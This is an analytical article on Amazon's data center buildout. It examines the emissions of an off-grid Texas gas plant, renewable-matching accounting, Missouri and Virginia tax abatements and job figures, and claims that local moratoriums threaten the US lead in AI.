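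The same caution applies to headlines about the country's biggest polluter. Webb compares the Texas plant's permitted emissions with the actual 2024 emissions of the James H. Miller Jr. coal plant in Alabama, which were more than 20 million tons. The Texas plant would exceed that total if it emitted about 60% of what its permit allows.

Amazon's spokesperson, Margaret Callahan, told Webb that the on-site plant won't raise electricity costs for Texas families. That is probably true of grid charges, and it fits the White House pledge to "build, bring, or buy" power. Callahan also said that the campus is "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow" and that Amazon is exploring solar power and batteries on site. But the application describes a plant that won't be connected to the local grid. Both can be true if Amazon connects the campus later, but it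 hasn't given a date. Governor Greg Abbott made the wait less predictable in August by halting data center approvals in Texas pending an audit.

Luke Metzger of Environment Texas objects that the state's grid is cleaner than a private gas plant because it has a growing share of wind, solar and batteries. The Texas grid emits an average of roughly 350 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the plant would emit almost 30% more for the same amount of electricity. But a new campus of this size would make the grid's own gas plants run more, so powering it from the grid might reduce emissions by less than that difference.

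Other companies are doing the same. The Texas Tribune describes a "shadow grid" of private power plants for AI, and Microsoft has a 20-year agreement to buy power from a 2.67-gigawatt Chevron gas plant in the neighboring county. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) cites an observer of Texas permits who notes that many gas projects of up to 500 megawatts received permits within a month. Approval that fast may leave a host community very little time to comment.

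However, Amazon has ordered 11.7 gigawatts of off-grid gas power by 2031, more than any other buyer in the world, according to BloombergNEF data cited in *Amazon's standard-bearer act on climate is wearing thin* (2026), a Bloomberg column in Newsday.

### What "100% matched" means

Amazon says that it matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy in 2025, for the third year in a row. This doesn't mean that its data centers ran only on wind and sunshine. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* gives the formula:

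**Share matched** = (energy from Amazon's renewable projects + renewable energy already in the grids it uses) ÷ Amazon's total electricity use

Amazon calculates this over a full year and across the world. It aims to buy renewable power on the grids where it uses electricity, but sometimes buys it elsewhere. If its wind and solar farms produce less than forecast, it makes up the difference with certificates. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable power generated, and companies can trade certificates separately from the electricity. The accountants found no significant errors, but they were checking whether Amazon had followed its own method, and their review was less thorough than a full audit.

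The power a site draws can be quite different from the power its owner buys. For example, a data center might use 100 megawatts day and night, while its owner buys the output of a solar farm that produces 300 megawatts for eight hours a day.

| Part of the day | Solar output | Data center's use | Use covered at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sunny hours | 2,400 MWh | 800 MWh | 800 MWh |
| Other 16 hours | 0 | 1,600 MWh | 0 |
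| Whole day | 2,400 MWh | 2,400 MWh | 800 MWh |

The owner can truthfully report a 100% match, although the solar farm covers only a third of the data center's use hour by hour. Other plants, many of them probably burning gas, supply the remaining 1,600 megawatt-hours. Google publishes both kinds of figure. For 2024 it reported a 100% yearly match but only 66% carbon-free energy hour by hour.

The purchases can still do a lot of good because the solar farm's surplus reduces the need for gas and coal at midday. Amazon Science's *How we count carbon emissions from electricity matters* argues that carbon accounting should reward projects built where they have the greatest effect. A solar farm in India, where coal provides most of the electricity, may prevent more emissions than one next to a data center in a state with plenty of solar power. But a resident who wants to know whether a nearby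 gas plant will run at night needs the hourly figure.

After counting the purchases, Amazon reports 3.74 million metric tons of carbon emissions from purchased electricity in 2025. Based on the average mix of the grids it used, the figure is 21.82 million, which Amazon gives in a footnote to its assurance statement. Using that figure would raise its total carbon footprint from 81 million tons to 99 million.

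The footnote's figure of 21.82 million tons also allows a check on Amazon's electricity use. At the US average of roughly 350 kilograms of emissions per megawatt-hour, the whole company would use about 62 terawatt-hours. Its water figures imply 89 terawatt-hours for data centers alone, so either Amazon uses unusually clean grids or the water-based estimate is too high.

Unlike the renewable match, the carbon-free share that Amazon has promised to publish every year will count nuclear power. How Amazon calculates the share will matter more than the percentage, because a yearly worldwide figure could be at or near 100% from the start, and residents would learn nothing new from it.

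### Why Amazon's emissions rose 16% in 2025

Amazon's carbon footprint grew from 69.55 million metric tons in 2024 to 80.85 million in 2025, slightly more than New Zealand emits, according to GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom*. News reports stressed a 34% jump in emissions from purchased electricity. Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* (2026) named it as one of two main causes, but it accounts for only 8% of the increase in tons. This breakdown comes from the data table that Amazon published in July:

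| Source | Increase, million metric tons | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Capital goods, such as buildings and equipment | 5.14 | 45% |
| Purchased goods and services | 1.92 | 17% |
| Inbound transport and distribution | 1.26 | 11% |
| Purchased electricity | 0.94 | 8% |
| Direct operations, mostly fuel | 0.24 | 2% |
| Everything else | 1.80 | 16% |

Making the steel, concrete and chips therefore added far more to Amazon's emissions than running the servers did, at least after accounting for Amazon's renewable purchases. But capital goods also include warehouses, and Trellis notes that Amazon doesn't report AWS's emissions separately, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the increase came from data centers.

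Amazon's carbon footprint will probably keep growing. Kara Hurst, Amazon's sustainability chief, said data center construction will push it up for years (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*). Amazon still aims for net-zero emissions by 2040, and S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) finds that its clean energy contracts are consistent with that pledge. But Newsday reports that Amazon bought only 1.6 gigawatts of clean power in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 7.6 for Meta.

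### How the 65% goal can be met while emissions rise

On 17 November 2026, Amazon set a goal of cutting its emissions per unit of electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Hurst (2026), in *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*, argues that this ratio shows whether Amazon is cleaning up its power supply, however fast the company grows. That is a fair reason to publish the ratio, but the effect on the climate depends on Amazon's total emissions.

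Total emissions are the ratio multiplied by the electricity used. If the ratio falls by 65%, emissions still rise if electricity use grows to more than 2.86 times its old level (1 ÷ 0.35). Similarly, Amazon's emissions per dollar of revenue fell 38% from 2019 to 2025, but its total emissions rose 58% because revenue grew faster than that ratio fell.

Amazon hasn't published its 2019 ratio, so nobody outside the company can calculate the target exactly. In the table, the 2019 and 2025 emissions figures come from Amazon, and the electricity figures are illustrative.

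| | 2019 | 2025 | 2030, if Amazon just meets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 20 TWh | 75 TWh | 200 TWh |
| Emissions per megawatt-hour | 275 kg | 50 kg | 96 kg |
| Change in the ratio since 2019 | | −82% | −65% |
| Total emissions from electricity | 5.50 million tons | 3.74 million tons | 19.3 million tons |

In this example, Amazon would meet its goal even though its electricity emissions were five times their 2025 level. Joshi (2026) estimates in *How Amazon’s new climate target helps its fossil fuel expansion frenzy* that Amazon had already reached the target in 2021, and argues that the target allows for the new gas plants.

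Joshi's estimate for 2021 holds only if Amazon's electricity use more than doubled in two years, which is possible but uncertain. The case for 2025 is much stronger. Emissions from purchased electricity fell 32% between 2019 and 2025, so the ratio fell by at least 65% if electricity use grew by at least 94%. Amazon's revenue grew 156% in that time, and its data centers probably grew faster. This assumes that Amazon calculates the ratio after counting its renewable purchases. If it used grid averages instead, a 65% cut would be very hard to achieve.

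Amazon based the goal on the International Energy Agency's pathway to net-zero emissions by 2050. In that pathway, the world's electricity use grows slowly enough for total emissions to fall as the ratio does, but Amazon has adopted only the ratio, not the slow growth in electricity use.

The goal might still limit how much gas Amazon burns. In the example, the Texas plant at its permitted maximum would emit 30.1 million metric tons, more than the 19.3 million allowed for the whole company. The limit's effect could depend on who owns the plant. Under the usual accounting rules, a company can't use renewable certificates to cancel emissions from fuel it burns itself. But if another company owned the plant and sold Amazon the power, Amazon might try to match that power with renewable purchases elsewhere.

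Amazon says it will report progress on the goal starting with its next sustainability report, which Newsday expects in mid-2027. If that report also includes the yearly electricity figure promised in October, a reader can multiply the two figures to see whether total emissions from electricity went up or down.

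## Tax revenue and jobs in host counties

Amazon pays much more in local taxes than it gives away. AWS paid $542.9 million in property taxes and fees in Virginia in 2024, according to Amazon, while Built Together comes to a little over $200 million a year for the whole country. So Garman has a point in treating the idea that data centers bring no local benefit as a myth. Amazon's main examples are:

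- more than $3 billion in taxes in St. Joseph County, Indiana
- $1.8 billion in taxes over 25 years in Montgomery County, Missouri
- $5,800 a year that a homeowner in Loudoun County, Virginia, would otherwise have to pay.

These are all gross figures. To find its net gain, a county has to subtract what it gave up to attract the data center and what it spends on serving it.

### What a tax total leaves out

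A tax abatement is a temporary cut in a tax. In many states, the owner of a data center owes property tax on the land and buildings (real property) and on the servers and other equipment (personal property). The equipment often costs more than the building, so a county can collect the full tax on the building and still waive much of the total bill by abating the tax on equipment.

**Sales-tax exemptions.** Many states don't charge sales tax on a data center's equipment. Garofalo writes that Amazon received up to $8 billion in incentives for an Indiana complex in 2024, apparently the one in St. Joseph County. ACHR News' *AWS Plans $11 Billion Indiana Investment* puts that project at $11 billion. The incentives could be so large relative to the investment because an exemption applies again each time the company replaces its servers. If Amazon bought $8 billion of equipment and replaced it every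 six years for 50 years, the exemption from Indiana's 7% sales tax would be worth about $5 billion. The state would bear that loss, since Indiana counties don't levy a general sales tax. St. Joseph County could therefore have a large net gain even if Indiana as a whole does not.

**Aging servers.** Missouri law sets how fast computers lose value for tax purposes. The table shows the tax on $1 billion of new servers at an illustrative rate of 2% of their value.

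| Tax year after purchase | Value as a share of cost | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | $17.0 million |
| Second | 59.5% | $11.9 million |
| Third | 42% | $8.3 million |
| Fourth | 25% | $5.0 million |
| Fifth and later | 10% | $2.0 million |

A 25-year forecast of equipment tax therefore depends mostly on a guess about how often the company will buy new servers. Buildings hold their value better. The Federation of American Scientists calls property value over time the most important part of any property-tax deal, but its own data go back only to 2021.

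**State school aid.** Most states give less aid to school districts with more taxable property, so a district that gains local revenue can lose part of that gain in state aid, depending on the state's formula. Virginia's formula counts real estate but not computers. Missouri's formula mostly uses local revenue from the mid-2000s, so a district there should keep its aid unless the legislature changes the formula.

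### Montgomery County, Missouri

In June 2026 Amazon announced a $10 billion campus of up to 17 buildings in Montgomery County. The county commission had already approved the tax terms, first as a framework in December 2025 and then in final form in January 2026, according to Shiner's *Montgomery County Commission approves tax breaks for Amazon data center*.

The deal uses Chapter 100 of Missouri's statutes. The county formally takes ownership of the equipment and leases it to Amazon for 25 years. County property isn't taxable, so Amazon makes agreed payments instead. ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commission approves framework for Amazon tax incentives* (2025) gives the schedule:

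- 2028–2032: $3 million a year
- 2033–2042: 5% of the normal equipment tax
- 2043–2052: 25% of the normal equipment tax

Amazon pays the full tax on land and buildings. The first four rows below come from the county's cost-benefit plan, as reported in Gray's *Billion-dollar tax break for Amazon?*, and the rest are derived from them.

| Over 25 years | 4 buildings | 17 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on land and buildings | $327 million | $1,554 million |
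| Payments in place of equipment tax | $75 million | $309 million |
| Equipment tax waived | $244 million | $982 million |
| Jobs required | 150 | 150 |
| Total Amazon pays | $402 million | $1,863 million |
| Total without the abatement | $646 million | $2,845 million |
| Share of the full tax paid | 62% | 65% |

Amazon's $1.8 billion already accounts for the abatement. Under the deal, Amazon would pay about 24% of the equipment tax it would otherwise owe. Quinn (2026), in *Google data center plan raises tax, transparency questions in rural Missouri*, writes that Amazon would pay less than half of what it would owe without the deal, but that is true only of the equipment tax.

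The bigger problem with the $1.8 billion figure is that it depends on Amazon building all 17 buildings. KBIA's *Montgomery County Commission approves Amazon data center tax incentive framework* (2025) gives the minimum investment as $8.5 billion, presumably for the four-building version. Amazon's announced $10 billion is only slightly more. If taxes rise in proportion to investment, $10 billion would bring in about $470 million over 25 years, about a quarter of Amazon's figure. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County* mentions only "hundreds of millions of dollars", which is consistent with the smaller number.

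Most of the money also goes to the schools. The Missouri Times' *AWS new facilities near New Florence will double tax revenue* breaks down the yearly real estate tax:

| Recipient | 4 buildings, in 2029 | 17 buildings, in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County R-II School District | $8.65 million | $43.7 million |
| Ambulance district | $1.04 million | $5.25 million |
| New Florence fire district | $0.60 million | $3.03 million |
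| County general fund | $0.51 million | $2.55 million |
| All recipients, including others | More than $13 million | $66.7 million |

The land used to produce about $8,000 a year in tax, so even the smaller version would be a huge increase. The school district's whole budget is now $16 million. But the county's general fund would get only about 4% of the tax, so the project may pay for fewer new deputies than people expect.

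The school district also gives up the most. The fire and ambulance districts opted out of the abatement, as Missouri law allows, and will receive their full share of the equipment tax. If the rest of that tax is divided in the same proportions as the real estate tax, at least two thirds of the waived money, or $160 million in the smaller version, would otherwise have gone to the schools. The district's superintendent, Brian White, still called the project "amazing" at the December hearing.

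State representative Jeff Myers told Quinn that schools and fire departments could use the new revenue to lower their tax rates. That would help residents, but Amazon pays the same rates, so any cut would also reduce its bill. If the cut were large, the county couldn't count on receiving the full $1.8 billion.

Amazon says its $7 million in community contributions is "separate from the tax revenue this project will bring". But $3 million of that, for emergency dispatch, appears to be money Amazon had already agreed to pay in the tax deal, at $1.5 million in each of 2026 and 2027. The other $4 million or so is small next to the $244 million that local governments will waive even if Amazon builds only four buildings.

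The county's agreement with the developer, NorthPoint, also freezes the zoning, permitting, road and sound rules for the project as they stand when the county issues the first construction permit. If the generators are louder than expected, the county can't tighten the sound limit for this site. The plan doesn't put a dollar value on this concession.

### The $5,800 in Loudoun County

Amazon took the Loudoun figure from *The Impact of Data Centers on Virginia's State and Local Economies* (2026), a report that the consulting firm Mangum Economics wrote for the Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group. The report's sponsors include a power company, a data center company and county development agencies.

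The figure of $5,800 per household is plausible. Loudoun has roughly 150,000 households, so the total would be about $870 million. A handout on the website of the Minnesota House of Representatives puts data centers' property taxes in Loudoun at $733 million in 2024, a third of the county's property-tax revenue. Washington Examiner's *Data centers* puts them at almost $1 billion in 2025.

The $5,800 figure seems to assume that without data centers, Loudoun would spend just as much and homeowners would pay the whole difference. Adding $5,800 to the tax on an $800,000 home would mean raising the rate from $0.805 to $1.53 per $100 of value. In 2016, when Loudoun had far fewer data centers, the rate was $1.145, according to Columbia Gorge News. Without data centers, the county would more likely have spent less or found other businesses to tax.

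The fall in the property tax rate since 2016 is better evidence of a benefit, though bills didn't necessarily fall. The owner of a home worth $500,000 in 2016 owed $5,725. If the home was worth $800,000 in 2025, the owner owed $6,440, compared with $9,160 at the old rate. Loudoun has also cut its vehicle tax, which saves the owner of a $30,000 car about $320 a year. The revenue hasn't ended opposition to data centers there, and Potomac Local News reported that Amazon agreed in October to drop four of them.

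Virginia pays for part of Loudoun's gain. Companies saved $1.94 billion in sales tax on $33.2 billion of equipment in the latest year, according to the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Even an industry group's report, the Northern Virginia Technology Council's *Virginia Data Centers Drive $40 Billion in Statewide Economic Impact* (2026), credits data centers with only a little over $1.5 billion a year in state taxes. Virginians who live far from any data center may therefore be worse off, even though Loudoun homeowners benefit. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the legislature kept the exemption in 2026 but added a tax on data centers' electricity, and it expects recommendations by 15 December for raising more revenue.

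### How many jobs last?

Data centers need many workers during construction but few afterward. Governor Mike Kehoe said that Google's data center in Montgomery County would create more than 2,000 construction jobs lasting two to three years and about 200 permanent ones. The construction workers would do about 5,000 years of work in total, roughly what the permanent staff would do over 25 years. An announcement that counts jobs without considering how long they last therefore makes the construction work look about ten times as important as the permanent work.

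Virginia's legislative auditor found in 2024 that data centers support about 74,000 jobs a year in the state. According to George Mason University's *STEP Brief 05 Data Centers* (2026), roughly four fifths of those are temporary construction jobs, and a typical finished data center employs about 50 people. Garofalo puts the number at 30 to 50, or perhaps twice that at a large site.

By that standard, Amazon's figures for Montgomery County are modest. The 400 jobs it announced would average about 24 per building if it built all 17. The tax deal requires only 150 jobs, at an average wage of about $85,000, so Amazon could fall short of 400 and still keep its abatement.

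| Place | Company | Investment | Permanent jobs announced | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison County, Mississippi | Amazon | $10 billion | At least 1,000 | $10 million |
| St. Joseph County, Indiana | Amazon | $11 billion | At least 1,000 | $11 million |
| Montgomery County, Missouri | Amazon | $10 billion | 400 | $25 million |
| Newton County, Georgia | Meta | $750 million at first | About 100 | $7.5 million |

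Amazon's 2024 investment in Madison County came with two and a half times as many promised jobs as the Missouri campus for the same money. One likely reason is that AI chips have become a larger part of the cost, and an expensive chip doesn't need more technicians than a cheap one. A county that estimates jobs by scaling up from an older project's investment is therefore likely to overestimate them.

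Newton County's campus has grown since Meta (then Facebook) announced it in 2018, so the ratio in the table is out of date. Garofalo reports that Meta received $355 million in incentives in 2020 from a development authority that Newton shares with three neighboring counties. People can easily commute to the site from any of the four counties, so it is hard to say how many of its jobs are local.

The local-hiring clause in Amazon's Commitment is also ambiguous, since "local" could mean someone who lived in the county before applying or someone who moved there for the job. Amazon's contractors hire most of the construction workers, many of whom travel from one large project to the next. A county could ask for each worker's home ZIP code at the time of hiring, with separate totals for construction and permanent jobs. Training can produce more local candidates, but it doesn't oblige anyone to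 hire them.

Amazon also argues that its buildings attract other employers. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon's $1.8 trillion bet on America didn't happen by accident* cites an Oxford Economics study that found an average of 3,900 additional jobs in a county five years after a large Amazon fulfillment center opened. But a fulfillment center is a warehouse with a big workforce and constant truck traffic, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of data centers. Garofalo finds no evidence that data centers bring in other businesses.

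Still, 400 jobs would be a lot for Montgomery County, equal to about 3.5% of its population. At $85,000 each, they would pay $34 million a year in total. Myers expects most of his constituents to keep commuting toward St. Louis anyway, and sees tax revenue as the real benefit.

### Do data centers pay more than they cost?

Amazon's data centers would very likely bring local governments in Montgomery County more money than they cost to serve, if the land would otherwise be farmland. In the smaller version of the project, which has four buildings, Amazon would pay an average of $16 million a year. Local governments would lose money only if serving those buildings cost more than that, and the county's entire budget is about $11 million.

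A data center's small workforce weakens the claims about jobs but strengthens the claims about tax revenue, because few employees bring few extra children into the schools and little traffic. In its presentation to officials in December, Amazon listed "a low number of employees and visitors at one time" as an advantage, according to Bruns, in *Missouri*. A subdivision of new houses, by contrast, could easily cost a school district more than it pays in taxes.

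Amazon policy executive Shannon Kellogg made the broader case in a July talk published by the Lexington Institute, pointing to Richmond County, North Carolina, which lost its textile industry decades ago and where Amazon is now investing $10 billion. A county like that may have no other company offering to pay for its schools.

This comparison leaves out the years before the tax revenue begins. Montgomery County has construction traffic now, but the yearly figures above don't start until 2029 or 2031. Amazon's early payments and another $3 million from NorthPoint cover some of that gap. The comparison also leaves out losses that don't appear in a budget, such as farmland.

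### Would Amazon have come without the tax break?

Almost any tax abatement looks good if the data center's tax revenue is compared with what the county would collect from farmland. If Amazon would have built the same data center at the full tax rate, the county would have collected more without the abatement.

By the county's figures, it and the other local governments get $402 million with the deal. Without it, they would get $646 million if Amazon came anyway and almost nothing if it didn't. The abatement therefore raises expected revenue only if the chance of Amazon coming anyway was below 62% (402 ÷ 646). For the full 17 buildings, the threshold is 65%. Service costs would lower both thresholds a little.

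There are good reasons to think the chance was higher. Commissioner Doug Lensing said in Missourinet's *Montgomery County, Missouri could become a hub for Amazon and high-tech growth* (2026) that a railroad, an interstate, two gas lines and a major power station made the site "a perfect fit". A $5 million federal grant had already helped prepare the site, which seems inconsistent with Garman's claim that companies are financing the buildout "without taxpayer money". Prince William County's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022) concludes that fiber, power and land matter at least as much as a low tax rate. In a 2018 research review, the economist Timothy Bartik estimated that business incentives decide between 2% and 25% of location choices, although few of the studies were about data centers.

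Virginia's legislative auditor, however, estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the investment covered by the state's sales-tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. A data center can serve customers from many places, so taxes can decide between sites that have power and land. One local official told the Federation of American Scientists that "incentives are necessary for data centers", but warned against giving away the main reason to want one. Montgomery's neighbor Callaway County approved a tax break for the AI company Crusoe on 1 December (Higgins 2026, *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center*). If Montgomery had refused on principle to offer a tax break, Amazon might have been able to build nearby instead.

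Even if some abatement was necessary, this one was probably larger than it had to be. Six months after the framework vote, the commission approved a deal for Google across the highway. KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026) puts Google's payments at $1.05 billion to $1.42 billion and the taxes waived at $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion. Google would pay about 40% of its equipment tax, compared with Amazon's 24%. On Google's terms, Amazon would pay roughly $50 million more over 25 years for four buildings and $200 million more for 17. The county may have bargained better the second time because it already had one data center and could more easily risk losing the next.

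Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, told Gray that struggling communities tend to offer larger tax breaks. Good Jobs First found an average cost of $1.95 million per job in 11 data center deals in 2016. Montgomery's smaller version would cost $1.6 million for each of the 150 required jobs. That is a very high price for jobs, but it matters less if the county mainly wants revenue.

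State exemptions carry a different risk because they usually have no cap. According to Garofalo, Texas expected its data center exemption to cost $130 million in 2025, but it cost about $1 billion. A county abatement can grow the same way if it covers every building the company adds. Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require a public vote before the city offers a data center developer any tax incentive.

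### Which documents show a county's net gain

The calculation itself is simple:

**Net gain** = taxes and payments received − taxes the land paid before − cost of added services − state aid lost − local money spent on the site

In 2029, the smaller version of Montgomery County's project would bring local governments about $13 million in real estate tax plus the $3 million payment, minus $8,000 and the cost of services. If services cost $1 million, the net gain would be about $15 million. The equipment tax they waived belongs on a separate line because they might not have gotten the project without waiving it.

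| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit plan | Yearly revenue for each recipient, and how often the forecast assumes new servers |
| Lease or abatement agreement | Payments, the job requirement, and what the county can reclaim if Amazon misses it |
| Agreement with the developer | Who pays for roads, and which local rules it freezes |
| Assessment records and tax receipts | What the buildings are worth and what Amazon actually paid |
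| Annual financial reports of the county and schools | The tax each lost to abatements, which government accounting rules generally require them to disclose |
| State school-aid calculation | Whether aid fell because of the new property |
| Employment reports | Permanent jobs, wages and home ZIP codes |
| Sheriff, fire and road budgets | What changed after construction began |

The cost of a sales-tax exemption appears only in state records, if anywhere. Virginia's law is a useful model because it requires a regular report on the total tax benefit, the jobs, and the state and local revenue, according to the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Virginia Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026).

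Montgomery County may need these documents soon. On 22 October 2026, an Amazon representative told the commissioners that the company plans up to 15 more buildings on a separate site of up to 890 acres (Houston, 2026, *Amazon plans to expand Montgomery County data center sites*). If Amazon asks for another abatement, the commissioners can cite Google's terms. They could also offer a shorter agreement, because by the time the new buildings open, the county will have several years of tax receipts from the first campus to compare with the forecast.

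## The warning that blocked data centers threaten the US lead in AI

A county could work out its taxes, water use and electricity costs down to the dollar without touching the reason that gives Garman's essay its title. He argues that if too many places refuse data centers, the whole country could lose the race to lead in AI. His argument needs four steps, and he leaves some of them unstated:

1. The countries that lead in AI will gain the most from it, and leading requires data centers in the United States.
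2. The moratoriums that governments are considering would stop a large share of new construction.
3. Companies couldn't simply build the same data centers in another county.
4. The country might never catch up. Garman writes that a lapse in focus could put it behind, "potentially irreparably so".

### Does the lead depend on data centers at home?

In May 2025 the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined seemed to have less computing power than Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. But Carnegie calls the American lead fragile, because the grid, permitting rules and political opposition are slowing construction while China tries to close the gap.

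American companies can also build abroad, and the Gulf states are offering them energy and money. But in March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*. The risk of such attacks is a good reason to keep much of the computing in the United States.

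The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, an opinion piece, goes further than Garman. It argues that a moratorium "pauses American AI" and that Chinese provinces will gladly absorb every megawatt that Loudoun County, Virginia, doesn't host. That is doubtful, because China isn't short of power. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about eight times as much as the United States. Chinese companies have had more trouble getting advanced chips, which US export rules have restricted since 2022, and rejecting a data center in Virginia doesn't give them more chips.

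### How much construction would the country have to lose?

Suppose the United States starts with 75% of the world's AI computing, and capacity would otherwise double every year both there and abroad (an illustrative rate).

| Share of new US capacity blocked each year | US share of the world total after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One tenth | 73% |
| Half | 63% |
| All | 43% |

Even if opponents blocked half of all new American capacity for two years, the United States would still have more computing than every other country combined. But if other countries also tripled their capacity every year, the American share would fall to 43%. A country could also have the most computing without having the best AI. Still, for Garman's warning to come true through computing alone, moratoriums would have to stop a very large share of construction, far more than a tenth.

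Construction is still growing. Companies invested $49.3 billion in US data centers in the second quarter of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Industrial Info, a market research company.

### What else holds up construction

Power is at least as big an obstacle as opposition. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Morgan Stanley expects US data centers to be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028, unless companies find faster ways to get it. In some regions, a new grid connection already takes five to seven years. Higher prices for gas turbines and memory chips are another obstacle.

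Many projects were running late before this year's moratoriums. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites data from the research firm Sightline showing that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were delayed. By February 2026, Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, though it expected more as moratorium proposals multiplied.

Texas shows that concerns about power supply and political opposition can be hard to separate as reasons for blocking data centers. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to audit every data center that wants to connect to the Texas grid, and halted approvals until they finished. Abbott said he was concerned that the surge in demand could make the grid unreliable, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause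 on new data center approvals pending audit*, but opposition to data centers was also growing. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the order could delay about 300 large data centers but doesn't cover many others.

Texas ranks first on Industrial Info's list of states by the value of the largest hyperscalers' planned projects, followed by Virginia, Indiana and Ohio. The Texas pause could therefore affect national capacity more than dozens of town moratoriums. Better local relations alone wouldn't have prevented it. A state worried about its grid needs more power plants and power lines, or data centers that can cut their power use when supply is short.

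### Who counted the $68 billion?

Uko (2026) attributes the $68 billion figure to Amazon in the headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead*. But when Garman warns about losing the race, he counts moratoriums and gives no dollar figure. The $68 billion figure was already in the news in September, so the press seems to have attached it to his warning.

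It comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), Data Center Watch found that local opposition had "blocked or delayed" 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June 2026. The Tom's Hardware headline therefore overstates the finding by using the word "blocked".

The same group produced the larger figure of $130 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 blocked or delayed projects from January to March. Its earlier counts make the trend less clear than either headline number:

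| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The first row is from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* (2025), and the total for 2025 is from TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The value nearly halved from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, when it was also lower than in the same months of 2025. But the number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March, according to Fortune (2026), and had reached 843 by the next count, so the lower value doesn't mean opposition was fading. A few very large projects can change the dollar total a lot. The average project in the 2025 count was worth $4.9 billion, compared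 with $1.5 billion in the latest one.

The $68 billion and $130 billion totals apparently include the full cost of each delayed project, so neither is the amount of money the country has lost. If a county delayed a $10 billion campus by three months, the total would apparently rise by $10 billion, but the delay would postpone only about $500 million of spending if the company had planned to spend the money evenly over five years. Amazon's pause in Burbank, Washington, to answer residents' questions might add $5 billion to the count.

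It can also be hard to tell whether opposition caused a delay. A developer facing protests may also be waiting for a grid connection, and might have been late anyway. Data Center Watch's free summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones. The group sells a detailed report with data on each project, so a reporter can ask for the split before using the figure.

The totals look large or small depending on the comparison. The 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch started tracking that quarter. But Industrial Info lists 2,441 US data centers, worth $2.48 trillion, that companies plan to start building between 2026 and 2028. The $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted in the first half of 2026 is 8% of that value.

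A gigawatt of AI data centers costs very roughly $50 billion with chips, or $12 billion without them. The project values may or may not include chips, so the $198 billion total could represent anywhere from 4 to 17 gigawatts. Even 17 gigawatts is less than half of Morgan Stanley's figure of 38 gigawatts for the power shortfall, and some of the projects are only delayed. But the total covers just six months, so opposition could become a bigger obstacle than the power shortfall if it continued at that pace for years.

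### What "over 100 moratoriums" means

Garman wrote that governments were considering more than 100 moratoriums, and Osmonbekov also describes them as proposed. A proposed moratorium doesn't stop anything, although it may prompt developers to apply sooner. Once in force, a moratorium usually stops new approvals for some months, but projects that already have permits can often continue. When it expires, the government can extend it, replace it with permanent rules or let applications resume.

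More than a hundred communities had enacted moratoriums by June, according to *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece that opposes such moratoriums. If so, Garman either meant another hundred that were still under discussion or was counting some that had already passed. If he was counting some that had passed, part of what he warned about had already happened, and investment was still rising.

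Many proposals to block data centers fail. By July, 14 states besides New York had considered bills to ban or delay new data centers. Six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that S&P Global cites. NYU Stern's center had expected Maine's bill to become law, but the state fell one House vote short of a moratorium, according to Data Center Watch. The NYU center thought a federal moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, was unlikely to pass.

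On 14 July, New York became the first state to stop companies from building large data centers, according to S&P Global. The moratorium can last up to a year. Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, set it beside Data Center Watch's first-quarter count, but those projects had stalled months before New York acted. New York also isn't among the four states where hyperscalers plan to invest most, so its moratorium probably removes much less capacity than the same measure would in Virginia. A count of moratoriums wouldn't reflect that difference, because one in a small Maine town would count as much as a statewide one in New York or Virginia.

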